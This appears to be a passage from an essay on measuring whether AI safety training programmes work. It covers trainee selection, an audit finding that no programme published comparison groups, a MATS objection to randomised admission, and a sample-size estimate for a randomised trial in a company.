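A company could combine the two by letting 12 people watch for four weeks and keeping four of them. But people competing for a place have a reason to hide what they don't understand, at the stage when they most need to ask questions. Someone other than the mentors should choose the four based on a few set exercises, and the mentors shouldn't report who asked basic questions.

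A programme needs a comparison group to find out whether its training works. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety programmes, and none had published such a comparison. She points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without pay, and people that determined might well have entered the field anyway. She suggests comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be about equally able. Most programmes are too small to do this alone, so she recommends pooling their data. Even a clear difference in employment would not show whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the same jobs.

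In the discussion under her audit, a MATS representative objected to choosing fellows at random among the best applicants. He thought AI might match human abilities within a few years, so every cohort mattered and MATS shouldn't risk admitting weaker fellows. He also argued that a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, the real aim, can't be observed directly in the near term, and that short-term measures could be very misleading.

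The first objection is weaker inside a company. If 34 product engineers are moving to safety work anyway, the company could randomly assign half of them to the staged scheme while the others learn on the job as usual. After six months, both groups would look for the same 12 planted faults. If scores had a standard deviation of two faults and the scheme raised the average by two, two groups of 17 would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few safety teams could spare 17 mentors at once, so the company would probably have to run the comparison over several intakes.
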